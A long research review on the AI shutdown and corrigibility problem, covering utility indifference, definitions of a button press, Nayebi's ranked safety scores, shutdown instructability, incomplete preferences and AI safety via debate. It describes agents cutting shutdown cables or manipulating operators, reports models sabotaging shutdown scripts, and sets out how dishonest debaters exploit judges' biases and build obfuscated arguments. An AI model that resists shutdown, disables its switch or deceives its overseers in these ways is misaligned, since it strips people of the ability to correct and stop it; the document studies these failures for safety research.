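An agent made indifferent to its shutdown button leaves out the code that stops the machinery, because the correction to its utility grows as the shutdown gets worse and cancels the loss exactly. By Theorem 6, the agent prefers an action that is better by any amount in normal utility, no matter how much worse it makes a shutdown. The agent would also give up its own ability to shut down for a utility gain of 0.01. Carey found that his simpler version of indifference also failed to preserve shutdown in subagents.

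The desiderata conflict with each other. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button can't use any resources to keep the button useful. Telling it to preserve its ability to shut down above all else would also be a mistake, since it might then devote huge resources to repeatedly checking that it still could. Someone has to decide how much this ability is worth, and the paper leaves that open.

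Soares and colleagues themselves describe the two failures in the same paper that presents the method, and they state in the abstract that no proposal has yet been shown to meet all the desiderata.

### What counts as a press?

The coin and machinery examples both show faults in the arithmetic. Even if the arithmetic were perfect, someone would still have to supply the set Press. The 2015 paper says in a footnote that it is unrealistic to assume a shutdown utility, but it gives no such warning about Press.

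The set Press is trivial to define when the agent can make only two observations, pressed and not pressed. In the real world, a shutdown order passes through several stages: an operator decides to stop the machine, her finger moves, a circuit closes, a signal reaches the computer, and software classifies the signal. If the cable is broken, she has pressed the button but the agent observes nothing in Press, so it keeps running, which is consistent with the theorems. A forged signal shuts the agent down even though nobody responsible for it wanted that. If the agent has falsely persuaded her that all is well, she doesn't press the button, and the agent observes nothing to show that she would have pressed it had she known the truth.

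An indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the links between its shutdown button and the shutdown itself. Suppose it can cut the shutdown cable and use the copper, gaining 0.01 in normal utility but making it very unlikely that a press will ever register. By Theorem 4, it cuts the cable. The chance of a press doesn't affect its decision, so the operator loses her button even though the agent has no wish to avoid shutdown. A comment on Arbital's *Utility indifference* criticizes the method for treating symptoms. The motivation for studying corrigibility was the hope that it would follow from a kind of intellectual humility, which an agent that is merely indifferent to shutdown lacks.

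Armstrong's 2010 version avoided some of this by its choice of event. He suggested making the AI indifferent to the outcome of a quantum measurement, then arranging for that outcome to set off the explosives with very high probability. The probability of the measurement stays constant, so the AI can't use it to manage the news. The AI also can't rule out either result in advance. If it could, the correction might divide zero by zero. But such an event is easy to define only because it carries no information about what anyone wants. If the event is instead a person's decision, the AI can influence it by talking to her.

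How hard it is to define the button event depends on what a press has to mean. If a press is just a particular signal on a particular line, engineers can define it and use cryptographic signatures to make it hard to forge, which is real progress towards Carey's small module. But if a press has to reflect a decision by responsible people whom the agent has not manipulated, someone must distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. That distinction is a large part of what corrigibility was meant to deliver, so under this stricter definition the proposal moves the difficulty instead of removing it. Soares and colleagues model a manipulative action as one that sacrifices some normal utility to change the chance of a press, but they point out that an innocent action can also fit this description. An agent might take extra trouble to make a helper corrigible, which would reassure its programmers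 and so make a press less likely.

Much of the later work keeps the event as simple as it was in 2015. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) represents the shutdown instruction as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and the machine blocks shutdown by setting it to 0. This model doesn't distinguish between cutting a cable and persuading an operator. *The Shutdown Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least states the condition that the button is always operational and within people's control.

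*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request, which people can make without pressing anything, and requires the right behaviour only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. This version describes what people want much better than a button does, but it gives the designer more to specify, because someone has to list the circumstances and the agent has to recognise a request.

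Language models already face this problem of recognition. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post, quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's account of a follow-up. According to Nanda, one model's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown script was a puzzle its operator wanted it to investigate, and resistance fell to zero when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. A Palisade employee replied in the same thread that this explanation is too simple, because models sometimes resisted even after explicit instructions about priority, and resisted more when those instructions were in the developer's prompt instead of the user's. The two accounts disagree about the cause, but in both,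 the models' behaviour depended on the wording and placement of the instructions.

### What counts as shutting down?

Once someone presses the button, the agent uses all its ability to maximise its shutdown utility function, so an error in that function is as dangerous as an error in the normal one.

For a program that runs on one computer and has done little in the outside world, shutting down can mean saving its state to disk and cutting the power. Soares and colleagues then consider an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of its machinery at once, it may injure people nearby. If it first has to take down what it has built, parts of it must stay active for hours or days after the order to stop. If it has to dispose of dangerous materials, it may do so in a way that satisfies the wording of its instructions but that nobody would have wanted. *A Pedagogical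 Guide to Corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones all over the world and ought to land them before it switches itself off.

People have started to test how models respond to shutdown requests in the middle of a task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts these requests at different points in recorded tasks. Tests like this can show whether a model complies, but someone still has to decide what the model should do at each point to comply properly.

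A shutdown utility is probably easier to write than the correct reward function, because it only has to describe a safe way of stopping, not everything people value. It gets harder to write as the agent's work spreads, though. It is very easy for a program on a single machine and hard for an agent that runs a building site, where people most need a reliable button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later made harmless shutdown a separate requirement.

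### Repairs to the arithmetic

Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning could stop the agent from managing the news. Their formula averages over the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and building the arm changes which cases those are. A counterfactual formula instead evaluates each option as if an outside intervention kept the button unpressed and left everything else as it was. The coin then lands on tails half the time whether or not the arm exists, so both options are worth 5 and the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

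In 2025, a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* claimed that an idea of this kind fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two utilities. In his example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If someone presses a button, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral. The button also adjusts his reward for the difference in walking time from where he is at that moment, so if he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10. Because the calculation starts from his actual position, it doesn't compensate him for earlier bad luck, so he has no reason to arrange for a press after a setback.

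The claim is right about the incentive to control the button. But the commenter adds that Bob won't spend even one second on a route that prepares him for both destinations, which is the same result as Theorem 6. Arbital's definition of the "switch problem" assumes a satisfactory shutdown utility, but it also requires the agent to want to preserve the switch when it can modify itself. By that definition, this repair leaves the narrow problem open.

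Another formula deals with Theorem 6 more directly. A comment on John Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) reproduces it from an old post by Soares. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal utility plus the shutdown utility it would have expected from a press. If someone does, it receives its shutdown utility plus the normal utility it would have expected without a press. Under this formula, the agent in the construction example values machinery that obeys shutdown at 9.99 + 0 and machinery that ignores it at 10 − 1,000, so it writes the code that makes the machinery obey.

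However, if the agent calculates the counterfactual part before it sees the coin, it credits itself with 5 when the arm presses on tails. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the agent is managing the news again. To prevent this, the calculation has to keep the coin on tails. The designer must also choose a scale for the two utilities, which determines how much the agent will give up to stay stoppable.

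Wentworth's own proposal divides the agent into two parts, each with a veto over its actions. One pursues the normal utility and plans as if the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does. The other pursues the shutdown utility and plans as if a press is certain, so it vetoes plans that involve helpers nobody could stop. Commenters point out that such an agent will make bad bets, because it acts as if the button had no connection to the person who presses it.

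In the discussion of this proposal, one commenter worries that the two parts will tamper with the signal that reports the button's state. The reply is that both parts have an incentive to keep the signal accurate, because each plans as if the button will be in its favour. If this is right, the agent has a reason to protect the link between the button and its own software, but no such reason to protect the link between the operator and the button. Another reply confirms that the shutdown part would not veto removing the button altogether. The thread also contains an unresolved dispute over a solution Holtman published in 2019. A critic who had spent about an hour on it expected it to produce successors that resist shutdown, though he had not found an error in the proof. A defender pointed to a simulation in which the agent declines to build such successors.

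Counterfactual reasoning makes the definition of a button press matter more, because someone has to specify which variable the agent imagines changing. Suppose that variable is a flag in the agent's software. While an operator is holding the button down, a stranger offers the agent 2 units of normal utility if the flag is off, in return for 1 unit now. The agent imagines the flag off, values the deal at +1 and accepts, although it knows that the flag is on and that it will lose 1 unit. Under the same formula, the agent refuses if the stranger's condition is instead that nobody has a finger on the button, because imagining the flag off doesn't change where the operator's finger is.

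Armstrong's later versions use other events. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone who wears one. An honest robot would average a reward of about 0.50 per guest, but a robot that gives everyone a wristband averages 0.99. One remedy is to reward the robot for serving guests who *would* have a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. They call this event "unriggable" because the robot can't influence it. They concede that the method doesn't help when people want the event to give them actual control over the agent, as they do with a shutdown button.

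Their other methods include making the reward depend on rare checks by a human, and githe agent a one-off reward correction when its goal changes. They warn that this correction is unstable, because an agent would not expect to lose anything by deleting it. In all these methods, an event is a function that assigns each complete history a number between 0 and 1, and the paper assumes that the agent knows the true model of the world. Such a function is easy to write for wristbands, but the methods don't help anyone write one for a responsible person's free decision to stop the agent.

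Armstrong also worked with Laurent Orseau on a more limited property, interruptibility, where a learning agent does not learn to avoid interruptions. They showed that some standard algorithms have this property. According to Arbital, one of them, Q-learning, values every state as if the agent will always be able to take the best action next, so it never learns to expect an interruption. News reports treated this as a general solution to the off-switch problem, though according to Arbital the researchers are not known to have claimed this. The result depends on the agent failing to anticipate interruptions, and a more capable agent may well anticipate them.

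In September 2026, Clark still considered designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction an unsolved problem. Several commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* partly blame the 2015 framework, because its theorems cover only agents that maximise expected utility, which describes neither people nor language models well. This is a fair objection to citing the theorems as proof that corrigibility is impossible. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an agent's only goal, thinks this might work without a major theoretical breakthrough, although he attaches conditions that he would not bet his career on. A different kind of agent might never need a correction term, but it would still have to recognise an order to stop and decide what to do with a half-finished building.

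## Do newer guarantees of safe shutdown assume less?

The 2015 correction term gives an agent no reason to keep its own ability to shut down. One remedy is to make obedience worth more to the agent than anything it could gain from its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds a set of theorems on this idea. Other researchers have worked out what the human has to contribute, or have tried to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. These newer guarantees assume less about human wishes than guarantees that require a correct prior or reward function, but they assume more about what somebody can check.

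### Five scores in order of rank

Nayebi starts from the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues and lets the assistant send messages to the human. The assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a yes or no. Five separate scores take the place of a single reward:

| Score | What it rewards or penalises | Weight in the example below |
|---|---|---|
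| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 1 |
| Switch access | A penalty for any change in how likely the off switch is to work | 0.7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 0.4 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing a range of side measures, compared with doing nothing | 0.3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B | 0.01 |

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of scores. The designer has to choose weights far enough apart that doing better on a lower-priority score can never make up for failing on a higher-priority one.

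The weights in the table are invented, with B set to 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty (Nayebi's c_min) set to −0.1. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 2 points on deference and could gain at most 0.8 on truthfulness, 0.3 on impact and 0.02 on the task, for a net loss of at least 0.88. If it lies, it loses 0.8 and can recover at most 0.32, for a net loss of at least 0.48. If it causes an avoidable impact, it loses at least 0.03 and can gain 0.02, so the net loss could be as small as 0.01.

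Theorem 1 states that if the gaps are wide enough, every optimal assistant waits whenever it can, leaves the switch as it found it, sends only true messages and keeps its impact to a minimum, and pursues its task within those limits. This covers four of the five desiderata from 2015 in a single round. The remaining one, about helpers and successors, needs a longer game.

The proof is short because the designer has written the desired behaviour into the top score. That isn't an objection in itself, and it has an advantage over assistance games, because Nayebi's assistant waits no matter how confident it is that it knows best. Its deference therefore doesn't depend on a good prior over human wishes.

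The messages help too. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the best policy without communication earns an average of 7/4. If the robot always asks and truthfully tells the human whether its code is legacy or modern, she approves only the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2.

However, the theorem's guarantee depends partly on the rules of the game. In the version with several rounds, play ends as soon as either side chooses to switch off, so the game excludes an assistant that hears the order and carries on. The switch-access score penalises only changes, so it gives the assistant no reason to repair a switch that was broken from the start. The assistant also asks for approval of every action, however trivial.

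### Who checks whether a message is true?

Engineers can test a switch by pressing it, so a score for switch access is much easier to supply than a description of human wishes. It also fits Carey's demand for a small module that someone can verify. But the formula uses the assistant's own beliefs about whether the switch works, so an assistant with a wrong model of the wiring could disable the switch without registering any change.

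Truthfulness is harder because the score compares each message with the real state of the world, which neither the human nor the assistant can see in this model. A simple program can check a message like "the file is 3 megabytes long". But checking "this code contains no back door" may take more skill than writing the code did, and a system more capable than its overseers will make many claims of this kind. For those claims, a truth test is about as hard to supply as safe oversight itself.

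A true message can also mislead. Nayebi's assistant chooses, from the true messages it could send, the one most likely to get the human response that scores best on its task. In the workshop version of the paper, Nayebi answers that the low-impact score blocks true but misleading statements that would lead to irreversible outcomes. This works only if the designer's side measures register those outcomes.

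Nayebi also writes that in practice designers would hard-wire the five scores into the agent. This assumes a solution to Soares's problem of how to aim a powerful system at anything.

### When the scores are learned

No designer can supply all five scores exactly, so Theorem 2 covers an assistant that works with learned estimates of them. It counts as a failure if the assistant doesn't wait, tells a lie or has an avoidable impact. The chance of failure in one round is at most

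C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C is the sum of one divided by each margin. With the weights above, C = 1/0.88 + 1/0.48 + 1/0.01, which is about 103. Almost all of this comes from the thin margin on impact. Even if the planning error is zero, keeping the bound on failure at 1% requires a model error below about 0.000024, on a total score that can vary by almost 4 points.

The permitted error depends on the weights. If the task's weight falls to 0.001, C is about 39 and the permitted error rises to about 0.000064. If instead the smallest impact penalty is −1, C is about 7 and the permitted error is about 0.0004.

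These figures are demanding because the model error is the largest gap between the learned total and the true total over all possible histories of the game. Nayebi's abstract describes it as a mean-squared error, but that is an average, which is a much weaker requirement. Suppose a learned truth test accepts a lie as true in one history out of a million, all equally likely, and is otherwise perfect. The mean-squared error is then less than one millionth. But in that one history the total is wrong by 0.8, about 33,000 times the permitted error, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

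The assistant might still behave well, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for safety. However, a capable planner searches for histories with high scores, and a history in which a lie counts as true is a good candidate. An average over ordinary histories is weak evidence about the ones such a planner would pick.

The planning error has a similar problem. Theorem 2 measures it against the best policy under the *true* scores, so a designer who lacks those scores can't measure it, and an assistant that plans perfectly with wrong scores can have a large planning error. If we instead judge planning by the learned scores, which a real planner would use, the same argument gives a factor of 2 rather than 4, and the permitted model error in the example becomes about 0.00005.

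For current language models, Nayebi suggests practical stand-ins for the scores, such as factual-accuracy tests modeled on the TruthfulQA benchmark. He notes that these work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and that agents working for hours will need richer data. Such tests can improve a truth score, but they measure average accuracy, so they don't limit the largest error.

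### More than one round

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to a game with several rounds in which the assistant can create sub-agents. The sub-agents are corrigible because, in the model, creating one means copying the same five scores into it.

The conditions on the weights become much stricter, because a small gain now might lead to large gains later. How strict depends on the discount factor, which is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point in this one. With the example weights, the conditions hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.002, so the next round must count for almost nothing. The first three weights must each be larger than the fourth, and with that requirement no weights can meet the conditions at a discount factor of one ninth or above, although Nayebi's proof suggests that suitable weights exist for factors of up to a third in the best case.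 Reinforcement learning usually uses factors above 0.9. When the factor is too large for the conditions to hold, Nayebi relies on clipping the rewards.

Theorem 3 also states that people benefit, but as printed this claim is nearly empty. It tolerates errors only if the assistant's task is worth more than B in every safe round, and B is defined as the most the task can be worth. Even if the task is worth exactly B every time, the permitted error is zero.

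Nayebi proves that if an attacker has overwritten an agent's values, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever misbehave. He therefore proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### What the versions claim

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* first appeared on 28 July 2025. Its abstract presented "the first implementable framework for corrigibility" and described the remaining challenge as ordinary machine learning, with the risk of reward hacking "pushed into evaluation quality rather than hidden incentive leak-through". Nayebi deserves credit for stating openly where the difficulty went.

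Nayebi revised the paper on 19 November 2025, removing that sentence from the abstract and claiming "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". The workshop version, published on 3 February 2026, keeps the new claim but adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi thus came to claim a more complete solution while claiming less about its practical use.

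The earlier wording is more informative because "complete" fits one round with exact scores but not the learned version with several rounds. *Corrigibility Transformation*, which offers a rival method for making almost any goal corrigible, still reports no goals in the literature that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Its agents accept changes that arrive through designated channels, so someone has to designate and protect those channels.

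### The vigilant human

An assistant can meet Nayebi's conditions and still do harm. In his example, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves whatever the assistant proposes. The assistant asks, tells the truth, gets approval and acts, losing 2 every time. To prove that people benefit even in a single round, he needs two more conditions, which he takes from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023).

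Ryan Carey, whose sign error defeated the assistance game, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind define an agent as *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: whenever the human requests shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue is worse for her on average than stopping it.
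- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral level that counts as zero.

They prove that every such agent has a non-negative expected value for people. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and it does. The result is therefore on average at least as good as stopping every time, and caution guarantees that stopping every time has an expected value of at least zero. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over a hospital's power supply, and a vigilant human would have good reason never to switch it off.

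Vigilance is a condition on the agent as well as on the human, because the agent must not deceive her or withhold what she needs to know. But vigilance doesn't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant human has no reason to stop the agent.

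The definitions also show what older proposals leave out. Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weak form of instructability under four conditions. One condition is that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, which the correction term does not ensure.

Finally, Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that picks the most useful policy among those that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. It is correct almost by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the human, so running the algorithm directly requires her true utility function, which moves the difficulty back to specifying the correct reward function. Carey and Everitt point out this requirement themselves, and add that anyone who had the utility function could build an agent to maximise it, which would make instructions much less useful.

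They present it as a target for approximate methods instead. Debate between AI advisers might help the human to be vigilant, and penalties for large side effects might make an agent cautious, without anyone writing down everything people value. This use of the definitions is more promising. However, the theorems require the human to be vigilant with probability one, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

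Nayebi criticises this earlier work for assuming an explicit human utility, but his own claim that humans benefit relies on the same vigilance condition. His result about waiting for approval doesn't need that condition, so it holds even if the human is careless. He measures benefit by the task score, so if the designer has misspecified the task, the benefit he guarantees is only by the wrong measure.

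### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley's theorems help to explain why so many proposals need an exact balance between running and stopping. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, sets out the six assumptions behind the main one:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
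3. It prefers higher chances of better results.
4. It doesn't mind if a gamble swaps one prize for another that it likes equally.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices.
6. It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

An agent that satisfies all six will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterward. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

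Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can prefer one history, meaning a complete course of events, to another only if both have the same length. For example, it prefers ten coins in five steps to one coin in five steps, but has no preference between either of these and one coin in two steps.

Incomplete preferences differ from indifference. If an agent values two options equally, adding one coin to either breaks the tie, which is why utility indifference needs a correction term. If the agent's preferences between histories of different lengths are incomplete, an extra coin doesn't make it prefer one to the other. The designer doesn't need a correction term, a shutdown utility or a prior over human wishes.

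The idea also fits into other frameworks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game and requires that the machine's ranking of outcomes not depend on its ranking of being on or off.

### What the training experiments show

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, reported training experiments in 2026. As Thorstad describes them, deep reinforcement-learning agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could step on a button that postponed their shutdown. The training reward encouraged agents to vary how long their games lasted while collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. The agents came close to the maximum on both Neutrality, which is highest when every available game length is equally likely, and Usefulness, which compares the coins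 collected with the most possible in a game of that length.

Thorstad's main objection is that this second measure misses a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An agent that always postpones its shutdown collects ten coins. A neutral agent postpones it half the time and averages 5.5 coins. Both get the maximum score for Usefulness, because each does as well as possible in the time it has. Thorstad calls the difference a safety tax and points out that it grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases.

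Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they think is better captured by the expected number of coins. The objection is also weaker when the loss is measured as a proportion rather than in coins, since with two possible lengths the neutral agent always collects at least half as many coins as the other agent. Some loss is unavoidable because the extra coins come from postponing shutdown, and the proposal is meant to prevent agents that will do whatever it takes to collect them.

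A more serious gap is between the agents in the grids and the agents people worry about. A neutral agent still postpones its shutdown in half of its games when it gives up nothing by doing so. The proposal requires that the agent not give anything up to influence its shutdown, even in situations far from its training. The same paper extends the method to language models, but the results Thorstad discusses come from grids. Someone must also define when a history ends. If the agent stops but a helper it built keeps working, a clock that counts only the agent's own steps will record a short history.

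### Does an order to stop change the agent's preferences?

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows shutdown is difficult. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an agent that respects human preferences also cares whether it is disobeying an order, contrary to the sixth assumption.

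Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop.

Who is right depends on what the theorem is used for. Thorstad is answering people who use it as evidence of an existential risk, and it is reasonable to ask them to show that future agents will care so little about human wishes. A designer who wants a guarantee would instead have to show that the agent *does* care about those wishes and interprets the request correctly. Carey's faulty robot, for example, dismissed every such request as a mistake. A solution to the shutdown problem that relies on the dog's conditional preference therefore assumes something about as hard to supply as corrigibility.

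Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose agents that seek shutdown. These agents have the kind of preference that Thornley wants to remove, so by his theorem they reliably try to get the shutdown button pressed. This design needs no balance, but someone has to make sure that an agent's easiest way of getting itself switched off is harmless.

The table compares the proposals by what each still needs.

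| Proposal | What it guarantees | Given components | Easier than the original problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayebi: ranked scores | The assistant waits for approval, tells the truth and preserves its switch | A switch test, a truth test, side measures, and an agent that really maximises the scores | Yes for the switch test. For the truth test, only where people can check the claims. Nobody knows how to build the maximiser reliably. |
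| Nayebi: human benefit | People do not lose on average in one round | All of the above, plus a correct task score, a vigilant human and harmless shutdown | Yes for small tasks that people understand. Probably not when the assistant knows much more than they do. |
| Carey and Everitt: shutdown instructability | People do not lose on average | Obedience, vigilance and caution | No if the algorithm needs the human's true utility function. Possibly if approximate methods are good enough. |
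| Thornley: incomplete preferences | The agent has no preference about when it stops | Training that instils this trait and carries over to new situations, and a definition of when a history ends | Probably, since the training needs no model of human wishes. Evidence from powerful agents is lacking. |
| Goldstein and Robinson: shutdown-seeking | The agent tries to get itself switched off | A route to shutdown that is safe and easier than any harmful one | Yes if the switch is within the agent's reach. Much less so if it must influence people to get switched off. |

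## How good must the human judge be for debate between AI systems to work?

Nayebi's truth test and Carey and Everitt's vigilant human both fail when an AI makes claims that people can't check. Debate is meant to help people check more. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hypothesised in *AI safety via debate* that honesty is the best strategy in this game, even on matters far beyond the judge's own ability. The judge is the most visible component assumed in this proposal, because every reward depends on the judge's verdict.

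### How a debate runs

Both AIs see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. After training, people can skip the debate and just use the answer.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than covering everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons that line, say by proposing Hawaii, loses.

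A debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if the rest of the opponent's case is good. Irving and colleagues therefore rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

### What a limited judge can decide

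The theory treats the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer some questions alone. It can settle more of them if an AI supplies an answer with evidence and the program only has to check it, in the way that checking a finished sudoku is easier than filling one in. A reply from a second AI extends this again. Alice wins on question q if she can make a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

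there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another layer of the same kind. According to Theorem 1 of the paper, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

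Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 97 up to 512 and 75 above it, so she must overstate at least one of them to reach 173. Bob names a false half, Alice splits it again, and after ten splits she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to check ten small additions and test whether one number is prime. If Alice had given the true count, Bob could not have won. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, the debate needs only 100 splits.

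### What the theorem takes as given

Bob can name the false half only if he knows the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes about 2 to the power n/2 steps, which is around 10¹⁵ when n is 100. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so the number of steps doesn't matter. Applying it to real systems requires assuming that training finds the best strategies and that debaters can locate each other's errors with a reasonable amount of computation.

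The theorem also assumes a judge who is right about the last small claim. This is easy to arrange in the proof, because the designer chooses the judge, and a program can test a single number for primality without error. Nobody can choose a human who is right about every small claim in medicine or law. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results only analogies and discuss at length how debate might fail with real people.

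### How often can the judge be wrong?

If a judge has to check ten steps and has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong, the judge gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In a debate that follows one line of argument, the judge has to decide only the last disputed step, so the same judge would be right 95% of the time. If three judges decide that step and each errs independently 5% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 0.7% of the time.

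These calculations treat the judge's errors as random, but a debater can look for them. Suppose Alice honestly makes 100 true claims, and the judge would wrongly disbelieve five of them. If Bob challenges a claim at random, he wins 5% of the time. If he knows the judge's prejudices, he can challenge one of those five and win every time, even though the judge is still right about 95% of the claims. Adding judges who share those prejudices won't stop him. A debate therefore needs a judge who is right about the claims that a skilled debater can steer the debate to, which is much more demanding than being right on average.

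Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may not be good enough for debate to work. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may have no argument that would change the judge's mind. They think that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' abilities become the main limit, but they leave open whether people are above it. If people are not, Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better judges, training judges, or at least finding out which questions judges cannot decide reliably.

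The one numerical experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a program as the judge. Two AI debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge picked the true digit over the false one on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

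This is good evidence that opposing debaters can help a weak judge, at least where neither can lie about the evidence, since a revealed pixel always had its true value. The liar found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to a dark gap where an 8 would have a line. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change that digit during the game, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

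### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which people took all the roles. The first judges, recruited online, often judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who still found the physics hard.

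Dishonest debaters found ways around the rules. Some avoided precise answers, so the researchers made debaters state explicit claims and examine one at a time. Others used an ambiguous word and decided later what it meant. To prevent this, the new rules let an opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater that had not seen how the debate continued. People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate answered instead.

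Barnes and Christiano found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate with reasonable effort. In their recipe for making one, a debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if it isn't, but the debater doesn't need to know which. Splitting each assertion in the same way gives four claims with one error among them, then eight, and after seven splits there are 128.

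When one of an argument's 100 subclaims is false and the opponent has no idea which, a random challenge finds the error 1% of the time. Even if the judge never errs, the dishonest debater wins 99% of debates, compared with 100% for an honest debater whose subclaims are all true. A fallible judge makes the two even harder to tell apart. If the judge errs 5% of the time, a random challenge succeeds in 5% of debates against the honest argument and 5.9% against the dishonest one.

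The honest debater can object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In one cryptographic example, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor, has any prime factors. The honest debater cites a quick test that shows it does, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but an opponent could reliably identify it only if they could factor the number.

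Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that an error is much harder to find in the claims about factors than in the proof. Their physics examples are more worrying. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument that looked much like an honest one for every problem they were studying, including one about melting icebergs. In the honest arguments they wrote out for comparison, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to side with the honest debater.

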